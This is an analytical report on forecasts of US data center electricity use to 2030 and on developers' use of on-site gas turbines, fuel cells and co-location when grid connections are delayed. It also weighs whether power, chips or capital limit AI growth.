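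AI also uses too little electricity today for the label to be right. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25% of data centers' power use, according to Energy Central, a website for the power industry. If AI's 30 GW were a quarter of the total, US data centers would already draw 120 GW, far more than anyone estimates. The label will become less misleading, since AI could make up about 70% of the world's data center capacity by 2030, according to McKinsey's *Data center demands*. If AI took the same share of the 14% forecast for US data centers, it would use about 10% of the country's electricity and other computing about 4%.

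The 90 GW would come to 670 TWh a year at a load factor of 85%, or 631 TWh at 80%. McKinsey's earlier forecast combined 606 TWh with just over 80 GW, which implies a load factor of roughly 85%.

Converting the 14% into terawatt-hours requires a total for US electricity use in 2030. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, use a forecast by NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. Their percentages imply a total of about 5,500 TWh:

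5,500 TWh × 0.14 = 770 TWh

Data centers would have to draw 88 GW on average to use 14% of US electricity, so if their peak demand were 90 GW, they would have to run near that peak almost all the time. McKinsey's 2024 forecast implies a smaller US total than the 88 GW figure assumes, about 5,180 TWh, but 14% of that is 725 TWh, which is still more than the 670 TWh that 90 GW would give at a load factor of 85%. The two figures match if the US total is only about 4,800 TWh, or if "more than 90 GW" means closer to 100 GW.

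McKinsey's growth rates leave a similar margin. The chart gives 23% a year for US data centers between 2022 and 2030, while the text gives nearly 25%. At the first rate, consumption would grow from about 120 TWh in 2022 (3% of US use) to about 630 TWh in 2030. At the second, it would reach about 715 TWh. The 90 GW and 14% figures are therefore roughly consistent, but neither is independent evidence for the other, because both come from McKinsey's modeling.

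Gigawatts can also refer to the size of a data center's grid connection, which is larger than the most it ever draws. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about 50% of their connection capacity on average, because operators ask for spare capacity for backup and maintenance. They forecast that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of connections. If McKinsey's 90 GW were connection capacity, data centers would use only about 7% of US electricity. Similarly, the 200 GW of large loads in the worldwide queue might draw 100 GW on average, instead of the 170 GW expected at a load factor of 85%.

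The comparison with California is wrong on any ordinary reading of "consumption". The state uses roughly 280 TWh a year, an average of 32 GW. McKinsey's 90 GW is nearly three times that average and well above the record demand on the state's main grid, about 52 GW. The average is much closer to the 30 GW that McKinsey gives for 2025, so someone may have attached the comparison to the wrong number.

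### What data centers use today

Forecasters can't start from a measured total, because most operators keep their electricity use private. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, not counting cryptocurrency mining. That is within EPRI's range of 4 to 5%. The research firm BloombergNEF put the share at 5.9% in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is far higher, at 366 TWh, or nearly 9%.

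A study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 estimated data centers' electricity use building by building. The researchers identified 403 large US data centers and checked each one with maps and satellite images, according to SMC España's *Estiman que unos 400 grandes centros de datos de Estados Unidos* (2026). They estimate that these sites used about 74 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, which is 1.8% of US electricity and an average of 21 MW per site.

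Even this study had no meter readings, so the researchers took each site's electrical capacity and applied several assumptions about how much of it the operator used. Carlos Gómez Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, told SMC España that the result is compatible with Berkeley Lab's 4.7%, since the sample covers only large sites and misses some new ones that don't yet appear in the images. *So much for green AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the 403 sites use more power than Michigan. That is doubtful, because Michigan has about 3% of the US population, and for the claim to be true it would have to use 40% less electricity per person than the country as a whole.

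Estimates for a year can change even after it has ended. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that 451 Research, its technology research arm, expected Virginia's data centers to need 12.1 GW from the grid that year. In May 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported a forecast of 16.6 GW for 2026, up 27.7% from the year before. That implies 13.0 GW for 2025, 7% more than the earlier estimate.

### Forecasts from chips, buildings and requests

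Smith and colleagues start with the equipment. They take market researchers' figures for the servers that manufacturers ship to the United States each year, and use an assumed lifetime (five years for AI servers) to estimate how many are running. They then estimate the average power of each type from its rated maximum, its consumption when idle and how hard it works. Finally they multiply the total by a ratio that covers cooling and other needs of the building. A million servers that average 5 kilowatts each, in buildings with a ratio of 1.2, would use:

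1,000,000 × 5 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = about 53 TWh a year

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the forecast. In the main case, AI servers used for inference, which means running finished models for users, operate at 20% of their computing capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh, or about a fifth, with no additional servers. With every uncertain input at its lowest or highest value, the total for 2030 ranges from 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3% of US electricity.

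The shipment figures are uncertain too. Analysts often estimate shipments by dividing chip makers' forecast revenue by an average chip price. Since Berkeley Lab's previous report in 2024, its data supplier has cut some forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Forecast revenue rose over part of the same period, because customers are buying fewer but larger and more powerful chips. Firm orders extend only six months to two years ahead. The supplier also counts all the world's custom AI chips as being in the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

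Forecasters can instead start from individual data center projects. McKinsey based its growth rates on a detailed list of them, and EPRI used state-level data on sites that are operating, under construction or announced. Forecasters then have to judge how many projects will open and when, and estimate electricity use from their capacity. The method works best for the next two or three years, because many of the data centers that will open after that aren't listed yet and many listed projects will never be finished.

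BloombergNEF's forecasts show how much announced projects can change the result. In December 2025, the firm expected US data centers to need 106 GW in 2035, 36% more than it had forecast that April. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the forecast had risen to 194 GW by July 2026. That was about 2.5 times the April 2025 forecast, made 15 months earlier, mainly because developers had scheduled so many new AI facilities.

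BloombergNEF's figure of 194 GW must be a maximum or a capacity, not an average. If US data centers drew 194 GW all year, they would use 1,700 TWh, which is 88% of the 1,935 TWh that TechSpot cites as a forecast for all the world's data centers in 2035. Headlines that call the figure "usage" therefore exaggerate how much electricity data centers will take.

Connection requests are the least reliable starting point for a forecast, because they include duplicate and speculative filings. American Electric Power, a utility with customers in 11 states, had requests for 190 GW in October 2025, according to S&P Global. That is twice McKinsey's forecast for the whole country. Customers had committed to only 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW for data centers.

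Requests can distort even a forecast that doesn't use them directly. Utilities and grid operators have to allow for new data centers in their own forecasts, and NERC builds its national forecast from these. If they allow for too many, the US total will be too high, and data centers' share of it will look too small.

None of these methods fully accounts for whether enough power will be available. Smith and colleagues, for instance, say they don't model changes in grid power availability, so they forecast how much electricity the servers would use if operators could plug them all in.

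### How the forecasts compare

| Forecaster | Published | Recent use | Share in 2030 | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | September 2024 | 178 TWh (2024) | 11.7% | 606 TWh |
| IEA | Early 2025 | – | – | About 430 TWh |
| McKinsey | October 2025 | 3% (2022) | More than 14% | – |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 4–5% | 9–17% | About 390–800 TWh |
| S&P Global | 2026 | 366 TWh (2025) | – | 728 TWh |
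| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 192 TWh (2024) | 11.8% | 649 TWh |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 5.9% | 12% | – |

The IEA's figure and EPRI's range in terawatt-hours come from Smith and colleagues' comparison. BloombergNEF also expects data centers to use 20% of US electricity by 2035. The forecasts differ in scope, since Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining while 451 Research includes it in its figures for grid demand.

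S&P Global and Berkeley Lab give fairly close forecasts for 2030, but this agreement is weaker support for the number than it seems, because they assume very different growth. S&P's total doubles in five years, while Berkeley Lab's grows 3.4 times in six. If Berkeley Lab is right about current use and S&P is right about the growth rate, data centers would use only about 440 TWh in 2030, or 8% of NERC's total.

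Forecasts have risen quickly. In a 2024 roundup by the trade magazine POWER, EPRI's range for 2030 was 196 to 404 TWh and Goldman Sachs expected 455 TWh. EPRI's range has since doubled. EPRI puts the increase at 60%, probably because it is comparing the new range with an update it made in between. Many other forecasts also rose in the year to February 2026, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

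This could mean that forecasters keep underestimating AI, in which case 14% is cautious. But they all follow the same announcements, so they can all be wrong together. Expectations for 2030 rose even though the estimate of actual use fell. Smith and colleagues' new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range Berkeley Lab projected in its previous report, partly because manufacturers shipped fewer AI chips in 2023 and 2024 than the earlier data showed.

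Much of the remaining difference between 12% and 14% comes from electricity use outside data centers. Smith and colleagues point out that NERC's total implies this use will grow 24% between 2024 and 2030, after decades in which US demand hardly grew. Total US use would have to rise by about 5% a year, but EPRI expects only 2 to 3.6%, according to Energy Central.

Forecasters therefore disagree about how much of the growth comes from data centers. They account for a third of it if NERC's total is used. *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026) reports that the IEA put the share at about half in 2025. McKinsey expects about three quarters over the next decade. The table applies each share to the same forecast of 649 TWh.

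| Data centers' part of US growth, 2024–2030 | Total US use in 2030 | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|
| One third | About 5,500 TWh | 11.8% |
| One half | About 5,000 TWh | 13.0% |
| Three quarters | About 4,700 TWh | 13.8% |

Data centers would use the same amount of electricity in each row. If other electricity use grows more slowly, which seems more likely than NERC's total, Berkeley Lab's forecast comes close to McKinsey's 14%. The number of terawatt-hours and where they are used matter more to a grid planner than the percentage, because a substation has to carry the same load however much electricity the rest of the country uses.

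### McKinsey's case that the US will build too little

In *Powering AI*, from July 2026, McKinsey argues that the US power sector is more likely to build too little by 2030 than too much. The country has about 40 GW of spare capacity in plants that operators can turn on when needed, and companies have committed to build about 100 GW more. Against that, 50 to 75 GW of coal and other aging plants will probably close, and demand will grow by about 120 GW. The low and high estimates of closures give:

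120 − (40 + 100 − 50) = 30 GW short

120 − (40 + 100 − 75) = 55 GW short

The shortage depends entirely on old plants closing. If they all stayed open, the country would have 140 GW available for 120 GW of new demand. McKinsey notes that utilities are already keeping plants open and reopening closed ones, but thinks this probably won't be enough. That may well be true in Northern Virginia or Phoenix, since a spare plant in another region is little help without a line to carry its power. Nationally, though, the shortage depends partly on decisions about whether to close old plants. The shortage would also disappear if demand grew by 25% less than McKinsey expects, or 46% less with the higher estimate of closures.

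McKinsey also argues that overbuilding would do limited harm, because power plants and lines built for data centers could serve other customers or replace aging equipment. By contrast, when telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they needed in the early 2000s, the cable could only carry data. The argument is convincing for a power plant near a city, but less so for a substation built beside a rural data center that never opens. Other customers could also be paying for the equipment for years before anyone needs it.

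The forecast behind this argument looks much larger than the one in the technology report. McKinsey expects computing equipment alone to need 121 GW in 2030, before cooling and other needs. It equates 84 GW of new computing load with 120 GW of total power demand. At the same ratio, 121 GW of computing load would mean about 173 GW of total demand, almost double the 90 GW in Alves's article.

The 14% may still be current. If the 173 GW is connection capacity and data centers use half of it on average, they would consume about 758 TWh a year, or 14% of NERC's total. McKinsey's two forecasts may differ mostly in what their gigawatts measure.

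McKinsey calls demand through 2030 "relatively certain" in all three of its scenarios, citing announced projects, secured places in connection queues and companies' spending plans. Its own analysis gives reasons to doubt this, since requests from large loads total nine times the growth it expects by 2030, and even contracted and high-confidence projects total twice that growth. EPRI's range of 9 to 17% also shows that demand in 2030 is uncertain.

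### Why demand could fall short

Better chips and software could reduce the electricity needed for each task. McKinsey's 14% forecast already allows for some of this, so only faster progress than it assumed would lower the figure. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, and total consumption falls only if efficiency improves faster than use grows. If AI use grew tenfold while the electricity per task fell by 70%, total consumption would still triple.

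Companies may also take longer to find profitable uses for AI. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, about a third of respondents said they were scaling up AI, and 39% reported a measurable effect on earnings. But 71% of organizations reported negative outcomes from putting AI into practice. Those answers are a year old and the technology has improved since, so they are better evidence of how slowly organizations change than of what AI can do.

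Financing is a more immediate risk to the forecast. The largest technology companies increased their capital spending by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2026 while keeping strong profits and cash flow, according to McKinsey. But some smaller AI companies and data center developers have borrowed heavily or spend more cash than they bring in. More than half of the new private companies valued at over $1 billion in 2025 were AI companies, and several had no commercial product.

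AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, after McKinsey published its analysis. Lower share prices would first affect developers who need new loans or investors. Existing servers can keep running, and companies that pay for construction from their profits can keep building. Local opposition can delay even well-funded projects, and McKinsey counts 4 GW that developers postponed because of it in the first quarter of 2026.

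A downturn now would have little effect on data centers that are nearly finished, but it could change the 2030 forecast considerably. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, so growth in the last two years accounts for more than a quarter of the 2030 total. Customers haven't yet ordered most of the chips for those years. If data centers' electricity use stopped growing after 2028 and the rest of the country used as much as NERC expects, data centers would use about 9% of US electricity in 2030, at the bottom of EPRI's range.

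## What do data center developers do instead of waiting?

Developers who can't get a grid connection in time mostly plan to generate their own power from natural gas. On-site plants supplied about 2 GW to US data centers in mid-2026, and developers had announced or obtained permits for more than 40 times as much. On-site power usually costs more and pollutes more than grid power, but a large AI campus can earn enough by opening a year early to cover the extra cost. Other developers build beside an existing power plant, pay for a new plant on the grid, or move to places where the grid still has spare capacity.

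### Temporary and permanent gas plants

The most common plan is "bridge power," in which the developer's own power plant runs the data center until the grid connection arrives and then becomes the backup. Vantage, a data center company, has done this in Virginia since September 2025. The local utility couldn't connect its site for many years, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines, which supply all of the site's power, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

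Other plants are permanent. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). Some developers sign long contracts with companies such as VoltaGrid, which install and run the plant like a private utility.

Utilities generally prefer combined-cycle gas plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The best convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but installing a plant takes about two years. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes the smaller machines that data center developers buy instead. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and typically produce 30 to 60 MW each. Reciprocating engines work like car engines and produce 3 to 20 MW each.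 Both waste more fuel than combined-cycle plants, but crews can install the turbines and the smaller reciprocating engines in weeks.

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little of the other pollution that comes from burning gas, so they are easier to permit. They cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,700 to $2,000 for aeroderivative turbines or engines, and their core parts last only five or six years.

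### Spare units and batteries

The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time on average, so a customer is without power for about six hours a year. It is this reliable because it connects thousands of power plants, and when one fails, others can replace its output. A data center without a grid connection has to buy its own spare generators.

Suppose a data center needs 200 MW and buys 30 MW turbines. Seven are just enough. Pandey and colleagues give an example with nine, where the eighth starts if one fails and the ninth allows for maintenance. The table shows what each spare adds, assuming for illustration that each turbine works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others.

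| Turbines installed | Time with at least seven working | Hours a year below full power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69.8% | 2,640 |
| 8 | 94.3% | 500 |
| 9 | 99.2% | 73 |
| 10 | 99.90% | 9 |
| 11 | 99.99% | 1 |

Matching the grid's reliability would take 11 turbines of 30 MW each, or 330 MW of equipment for 200 MW of demand. Larger turbines require more spare capacity, because the spare for a single 400 MW turbine is another 400 MW turbine. Spares also don't help if the gas pipeline fails and every unit stops at once.

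Many AI companies save money by accepting more interruptions, since a training run can restart from its last saved point. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Nine turbines would be enough to meet that target.

Batteries smooth out swings in power use that are too fast for gas engines to follow. In AI training, up to hundreds of thousands of chips work as a single computer, and their power use rises during heavy calculation and drops while they exchange data. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* cites an IEA example in which one block of a data center went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Some of the fastest gas engines take about seven seconds to go from zero to full power.

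A battery can fill that gap while the engines catch up. It has to supply a lot of power but very little energy. Delivering 24 MW for seven seconds takes only 47 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric car batteries hold. At Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can wear out the shafts of turbines and generators, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

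### The wait for turbines

Buyers used to wait about 18 months for a gas turbine. By June 2026 they were waiting three to four years, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, and the largest models take longer. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, has orders and reservations for 116 GW and is booking deliveries for 2031, the World Economic Forum reports. The company plans to raise production to 24 GW a year. At that rate, it would need almost five years to clear the backlog.

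Gas turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember the last boom. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, but orders then collapsed, and its yearly output dropped below 10 GW at its lowest between 2017 and 2022. Only four Western companies make most of the turbine blades, which must withstand extreme heat and speed, and those companies also supply jet engine makers.

Some data center developers order small turbines and engines, which arrive sooner than larger machines. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the wait at 12 to 36 months for small turbines and 15 to 24 months for engines. The capacity of engines planned for US data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026). The developer Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is developing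 a passenger jet and had never sold a power generator before.

Like the connection queue, the turbine backlog contains speculative requests. Holbrook and colleagues found buyers who had paid deposits but had no data center to supply. One holder sold a delivery slot for 16% more than the turbine's price, or 46% more after all costs. If many orders are speculative, the wait could shorten quickly once buyers start canceling.

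### What a year's earlier start is worth

A campus with a maximum demand of 1 GW uses about 7.4 TWh a year. Thomas estimates in *Bypassing the Grid* that AI data centers earn $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Microsoft's contract with Nebius, which rents out AI chips, supports this estimate. Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt each year.

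Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. The cost per megawatt-hour depends mostly on how long the plant runs. The table assumes 8% interest, gas at $4 per million British thermal units, and a plant that turns 36% of the fuel's energy into electricity. It compares the plant's cost per megawatt-hour with grid power at $85, roughly the average US industrial price.

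| Years to recover the plant's cost | Plant, per MWh | Fuel, per MWh | Total | Extra cost over grid power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $78 | $38 | $116 | $31 |
| 5 | $168 | $38 | $206 | $121 |

These rough estimates leave out maintenance, which would raise the cost, and the plant's resale value, which would lower it. They also slightly overstate the plant's cost per megawatt-hour, because a campus with 1 GW of computing equipment needs additional power for cooling.

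For the whole campus, the extra cost comes to about $230 million a year over 15 years, or $900 million a year over five. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the yearly revenue.

Revenue isn't profit, though, so the gain from opening early depends on whether the company has already bought its chips. If it has, the chips lose value while they sit idle, and nearly all the lost revenue is a real loss. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason developers treat speed as non-negotiable. If the company can postpone buying the chips, it loses only a year's profit. At an assumed margin of 20%, that would be $2.0 to $2.4 billion, still more than twice the extra cost of power.

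But a $2 billion profit wouldn't pay for a $5 billion plant the company scrapped after one year. A developer who needs the power for only a year has to rent the equipment, resell it or keep running it. xAI, for example, rented many of its first turbines.

Holbrook and colleagues put the value of power much higher, estimating that an AI company can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to its models, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on this market to investors. The case for opening early doesn't depend on their estimate.

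### How much on-site power exists

Thomas, who runs the data company Cleanview, checked permits and satellite images for 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power. Together they plan about 90 GW:

- Developers have announced 53.3 GW that doesn't yet have permits.
- Another 32.5 GW has permits, but construction hasn't begun.
- Power plants totaling 1.1 GW are under construction.
- Only 2.0 GW is running, about 1.5 GW of it at xAI's two sites near Memphis.

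A permit is weak evidence that a plant will open. Holbrook and colleagues found that one applicant in Texas paid $900 and received a standard permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant within four weeks. The permit didn't require a tenant, a loan or a gas supply.

Other counts differ mainly because they cover different projects or stages.

| Account | What it covers | Planned | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
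| Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) | On-site gas worldwide, March | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW |
| *The IEA Weighs in* | On-site power, almost all in the US | 70 GW | 5.6 GW |
| Martos | US gas plants mainly for data centers, including off-site ones, August | 189 GW | 16.9 GW |
| EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) | Gas plants alongside US data centers, November | 165 GW | – |

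The planned totals in the first and third rows include plants under construction. Some counts may also include a plant as soon as work starts on the data center it will supply. Thomas lists 7.8 GW of on-site power at data centers under construction, but work on the power plant hasn't started at most of these sites.

He expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide in 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. S&P Global expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW of North American data center demand by the end of the decade. Both forecasts are far below the announced total.

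Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic because they count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power. Orders are better evidence than announcements, but they also describe developers reselling turbines after projects failed.

### Project Jupiter

Projects that don't rely on the grid can still be delayed. One example is Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in southern New Mexico. The developers plan about 1.3 GW of computing equipment and up to 2.45 GW of on-site power. The county approved $165 billion in bonds for the project and exempted it from property tax for 30 years.

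In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits for two groups of gas turbines. A plant of this kind that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a much longer federal review. One group could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so the developers offered to limit its operation to keep emissions at 248.9 tons. State regulators considered that limit too close to the threshold to enforce, and the developers lowered both limits to 245 tons.

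The public then sent more than 7,000 comments, and the state agreed to hold a hearing. On 27 April 2026 the developers withdrew the applications and switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court put the new permit process on hold, and on 1 September it refused to lift the hold even temporarily.

The project also needs a gas pipeline. The pipeline company was supposed to have it running by 15 August 2026 but didn't have an approved route on that date. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

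Fuel cells have other drawbacks. At the prices Pandey and colleagues give, 2.45 GW of them would cost $7.4 to $9.8 billion. Bloom was making about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026, though it planned to double that by December. The site may also need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, devices that release electricity quickly, to handle sudden changes in demand. The largest comparable installation has 58 MW.

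If the mid-2028 date holds, Jupiter will reach full power about two and a half years after its first permit application. That is much shorter than the seven years a connection can take in Northern Virginia, but longer than the two years some US utilities needed to build a short power line.

### Power without an on-site gas plant

A developer can also build beside an existing power plant and take electricity from it directly, which is called co-location. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved this for a 760 MW data center next to a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. The data center can avoid waiting for new lines, but the grid loses up to 760 MW that other customers could have used. The regulators therefore required that, in an emergency, the data center cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes so that the plant can send its full output to the grid. Federal regulators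 told PJM in December 2025 to rewrite its co-location rules, partly to keep other customers from paying more for the grid.

Paying for a new plant on the grid avoids that loss. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building combined-cycle plants to supply Meta's Hyperion campus over public lines. Arshad reports that some states now require data centers to bring their own power. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that developers who bring new generation can get connected faster, but that in many US regions they can meet the requirement with gas. Ireland requires new data centers to match at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable power.

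Solar panels with batteries need no gas supply and face far fewer air permit problems. Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada this way since June 2025. It uses 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center had power 99.2% of the time over seven months.

A 1 GW campus would need about 3.4 GW of panels and, to get through 16 hours without sun, 13,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, more than 200 times as much as the Nevada site has. Several cloudy days would require even more. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that circuit breakers detect a fault by its surge of current, and solar panels and batteries produce a much smaller surge than engines do. An off-grid site would need extra machines to make the breakers work reliably.

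Some developers move to where power or permits are easier to get. Microsoft chose a site in Atlanta for its reliable grid supply, which let it leave out on-site generation for its AI chips. xAI put its second Memphis data center near the state border and built the power plant on the Mississippi side, where it could run turbines for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued xAI over those turbines, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US as a whole to run out of spare grid capacity by 2027, so places that still have it may soon be hard to find.

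### Emissions, and whether temporary plants will stay

Engines and simple turbines emit 63 to 80% more greenhouse gas per megawatt-hour than average US grid power, including methane leaks, according to Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*. Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit only 7 to 10% more. Because these figures are based on today's grid, connecting to the grid will reduce emissions less than they suggest if utilities build new gas plants to supply data centers.

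BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built and ran every gas plant announced for a US data center site, emissions would rise by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total, and that the plants would emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. These figures are hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026), which put emissions from 99 proposed plants at 318 million tons.

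The 10% is most likely a net figure, which subtracts what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers. If 318 million tons is 20% of the sector's emissions, then 345 million tons is about 22%. For the net increase to be 10%, on-site power would have to emit about 85% more than the grid, which is close to the top of Hausfather's range.

If only 15 to 27 GW of the 165 GW opened, in line with the IEA's forecast for 2030, the increase would be about 0.9 to 1.6% of the sector's emissions instead of 10%.

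BloombergNEF is more worried that plants meant to be temporary will keep running after the grid connection arrives. In the cost estimate above, the plant's fuel costs about $38 per megawatt-hour, less than half the price of grid power. A company that has already paid for its plant could therefore save money by leaving it on, even after paying for maintenance.

Supporters of on-site power reply that the plants could later help the grid. The plants could replace a data center's diesel backup generators or supply other customers when power is short. Ireland already requires new data centers to provide generation or storage equal to their maximum grid demand and to offer the output on the wholesale market.

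Whether this resolves the concern about emissions depends on how often the plants run. At Hausfather's emission rate, 1 GW of simple turbines running 60% of the time would emit about 3.7 million tons a year. If they ran only 5% of the time, when the grid was shortest of power, they would emit about 0.3 million tons. American developers generally don't have to make that change. A plant that sells power to the grid also needs its own grid connection.

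813 small gas generators will supply only Meta's data center in El Paso for the first five years. Thomas expects the local utility to then seek approval to connect them to the grid.

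## Is the grid what limits the growth of AI?

The grid limits where and when many data centers can open, but it doesn't yet seem to limit the world's total AI computing capacity. That capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, the publication list of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chips are also scarce, and many late data centers have several problems at once. The widely repeated claim that half of the US capacity planned for 2026 was delayed or cancelled began as a forecast that mostly predicted delays. Local opposition may become as serious an obstacle as the grid.

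### The competing answers

According to Alves, McKinsey describes access to power as an emerging structural constraint on AI, which implies a lasting problem. The main reason, according to McKinsey's *Data centers*, is that companies can often build a data center faster than a utility can reinforce the grid. The Washington think tank CSIS also treats power as the obstacle in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, and advises policymakers to plan for long-term growth in computing regardless of short-term shocks.

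Going by McKinsey's figures, the price of power, at least, doesn't seem to be much of a limit. Electricity makes up 60 to 70% of a data center's operating costs, but operating profit before interest, taxes and depreciation can reach 80% of revenue. At that margin, electricity costs 12 to 14% of revenue. If its price doubled, the operator would still keep 66 to 68% of revenue, though it would have to pay for the building out of that.

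*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that America has enough electricity but can't get it to data centers. Its example is xAI's first Memphis site, which could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to make up the difference. Allianz agrees that the critical bottleneck is the grid, not the number of power plants.

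The United States has plenty of unused generating capacity in most hours. It uses about 4,200 TWh a year, an average of 480 GW, and has roughly 1,320 GW of power plants. Some of the difference is solar and wind capacity that can't run on demand, but many other plants stand idle except in the few hours when demand is high. The surplus disappears in those hours. Works in Progress itself reports that PJM couldn't buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet its expected demand, and that ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in Texas for the summer of 2028.

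Works in Progress blames the connection queue for part of that shortage. PJM's 2025 capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available when needed, cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Many renewable projects had been in PJM's queue for five years or more. The magazine says the auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of them had been connected.

A third group thinks that rich companies can buy their way past the problem. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho and colleagues that calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". The cost of a large AI data center supports them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the debt behind a set of data centers for the AI company Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lent $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold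 1.43 GW of computing equipment:

$34.5 billion + ($15.2 billion ÷ 1.43) = about $45 billion per GW

The chips and buildings for a 1 GW AI data center cost $45 billion, and an on-site power plant adds about $5 billion. A company that can raise $45 billion is unlikely to give up the project over another $5 billion.

Hertz-Shargel and Seiple of Wood Mackenzie doubt that money is enough. In their account, data center companies can wait up to ten years for full grid service, pay extra for on-site power, or accept a non-firm connection, which the grid operator may interrupt. Many promise customers less than an hour of downtime a year, so frequent interruptions would break their contracts. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple don't expect on-site power to work on a large scale either, because of the cost of backup equipment and the engineering each site needs. They do expect companies that can run reliably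 without full grid service to grow faster than their rivals.

Others think chip supply or memory speed will limit AI's growth before the grid does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 while customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that when a model generates an answer, the chips usually spend longer moving data from memory than calculating. Faster memory would let chips that already have power do more work.

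The Information, a technology news site, called capital the main bottleneck after a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies rent out AI computing and need a lot of outside money to build it, so capital is likely to look scarcer to them than to Google or Microsoft.

### Evidence that would separate the answers

The grid is the limit if a company could run more computing right away with a better connection. Suppose it has chips that need 300 MW but powered buildings for only 200 MW. Another 100 MW of power would let it run the remaining chips, while any new chips would go into storage. If it has chips that need 200 MW and power for 300 MW, the limit is its supply of chips.

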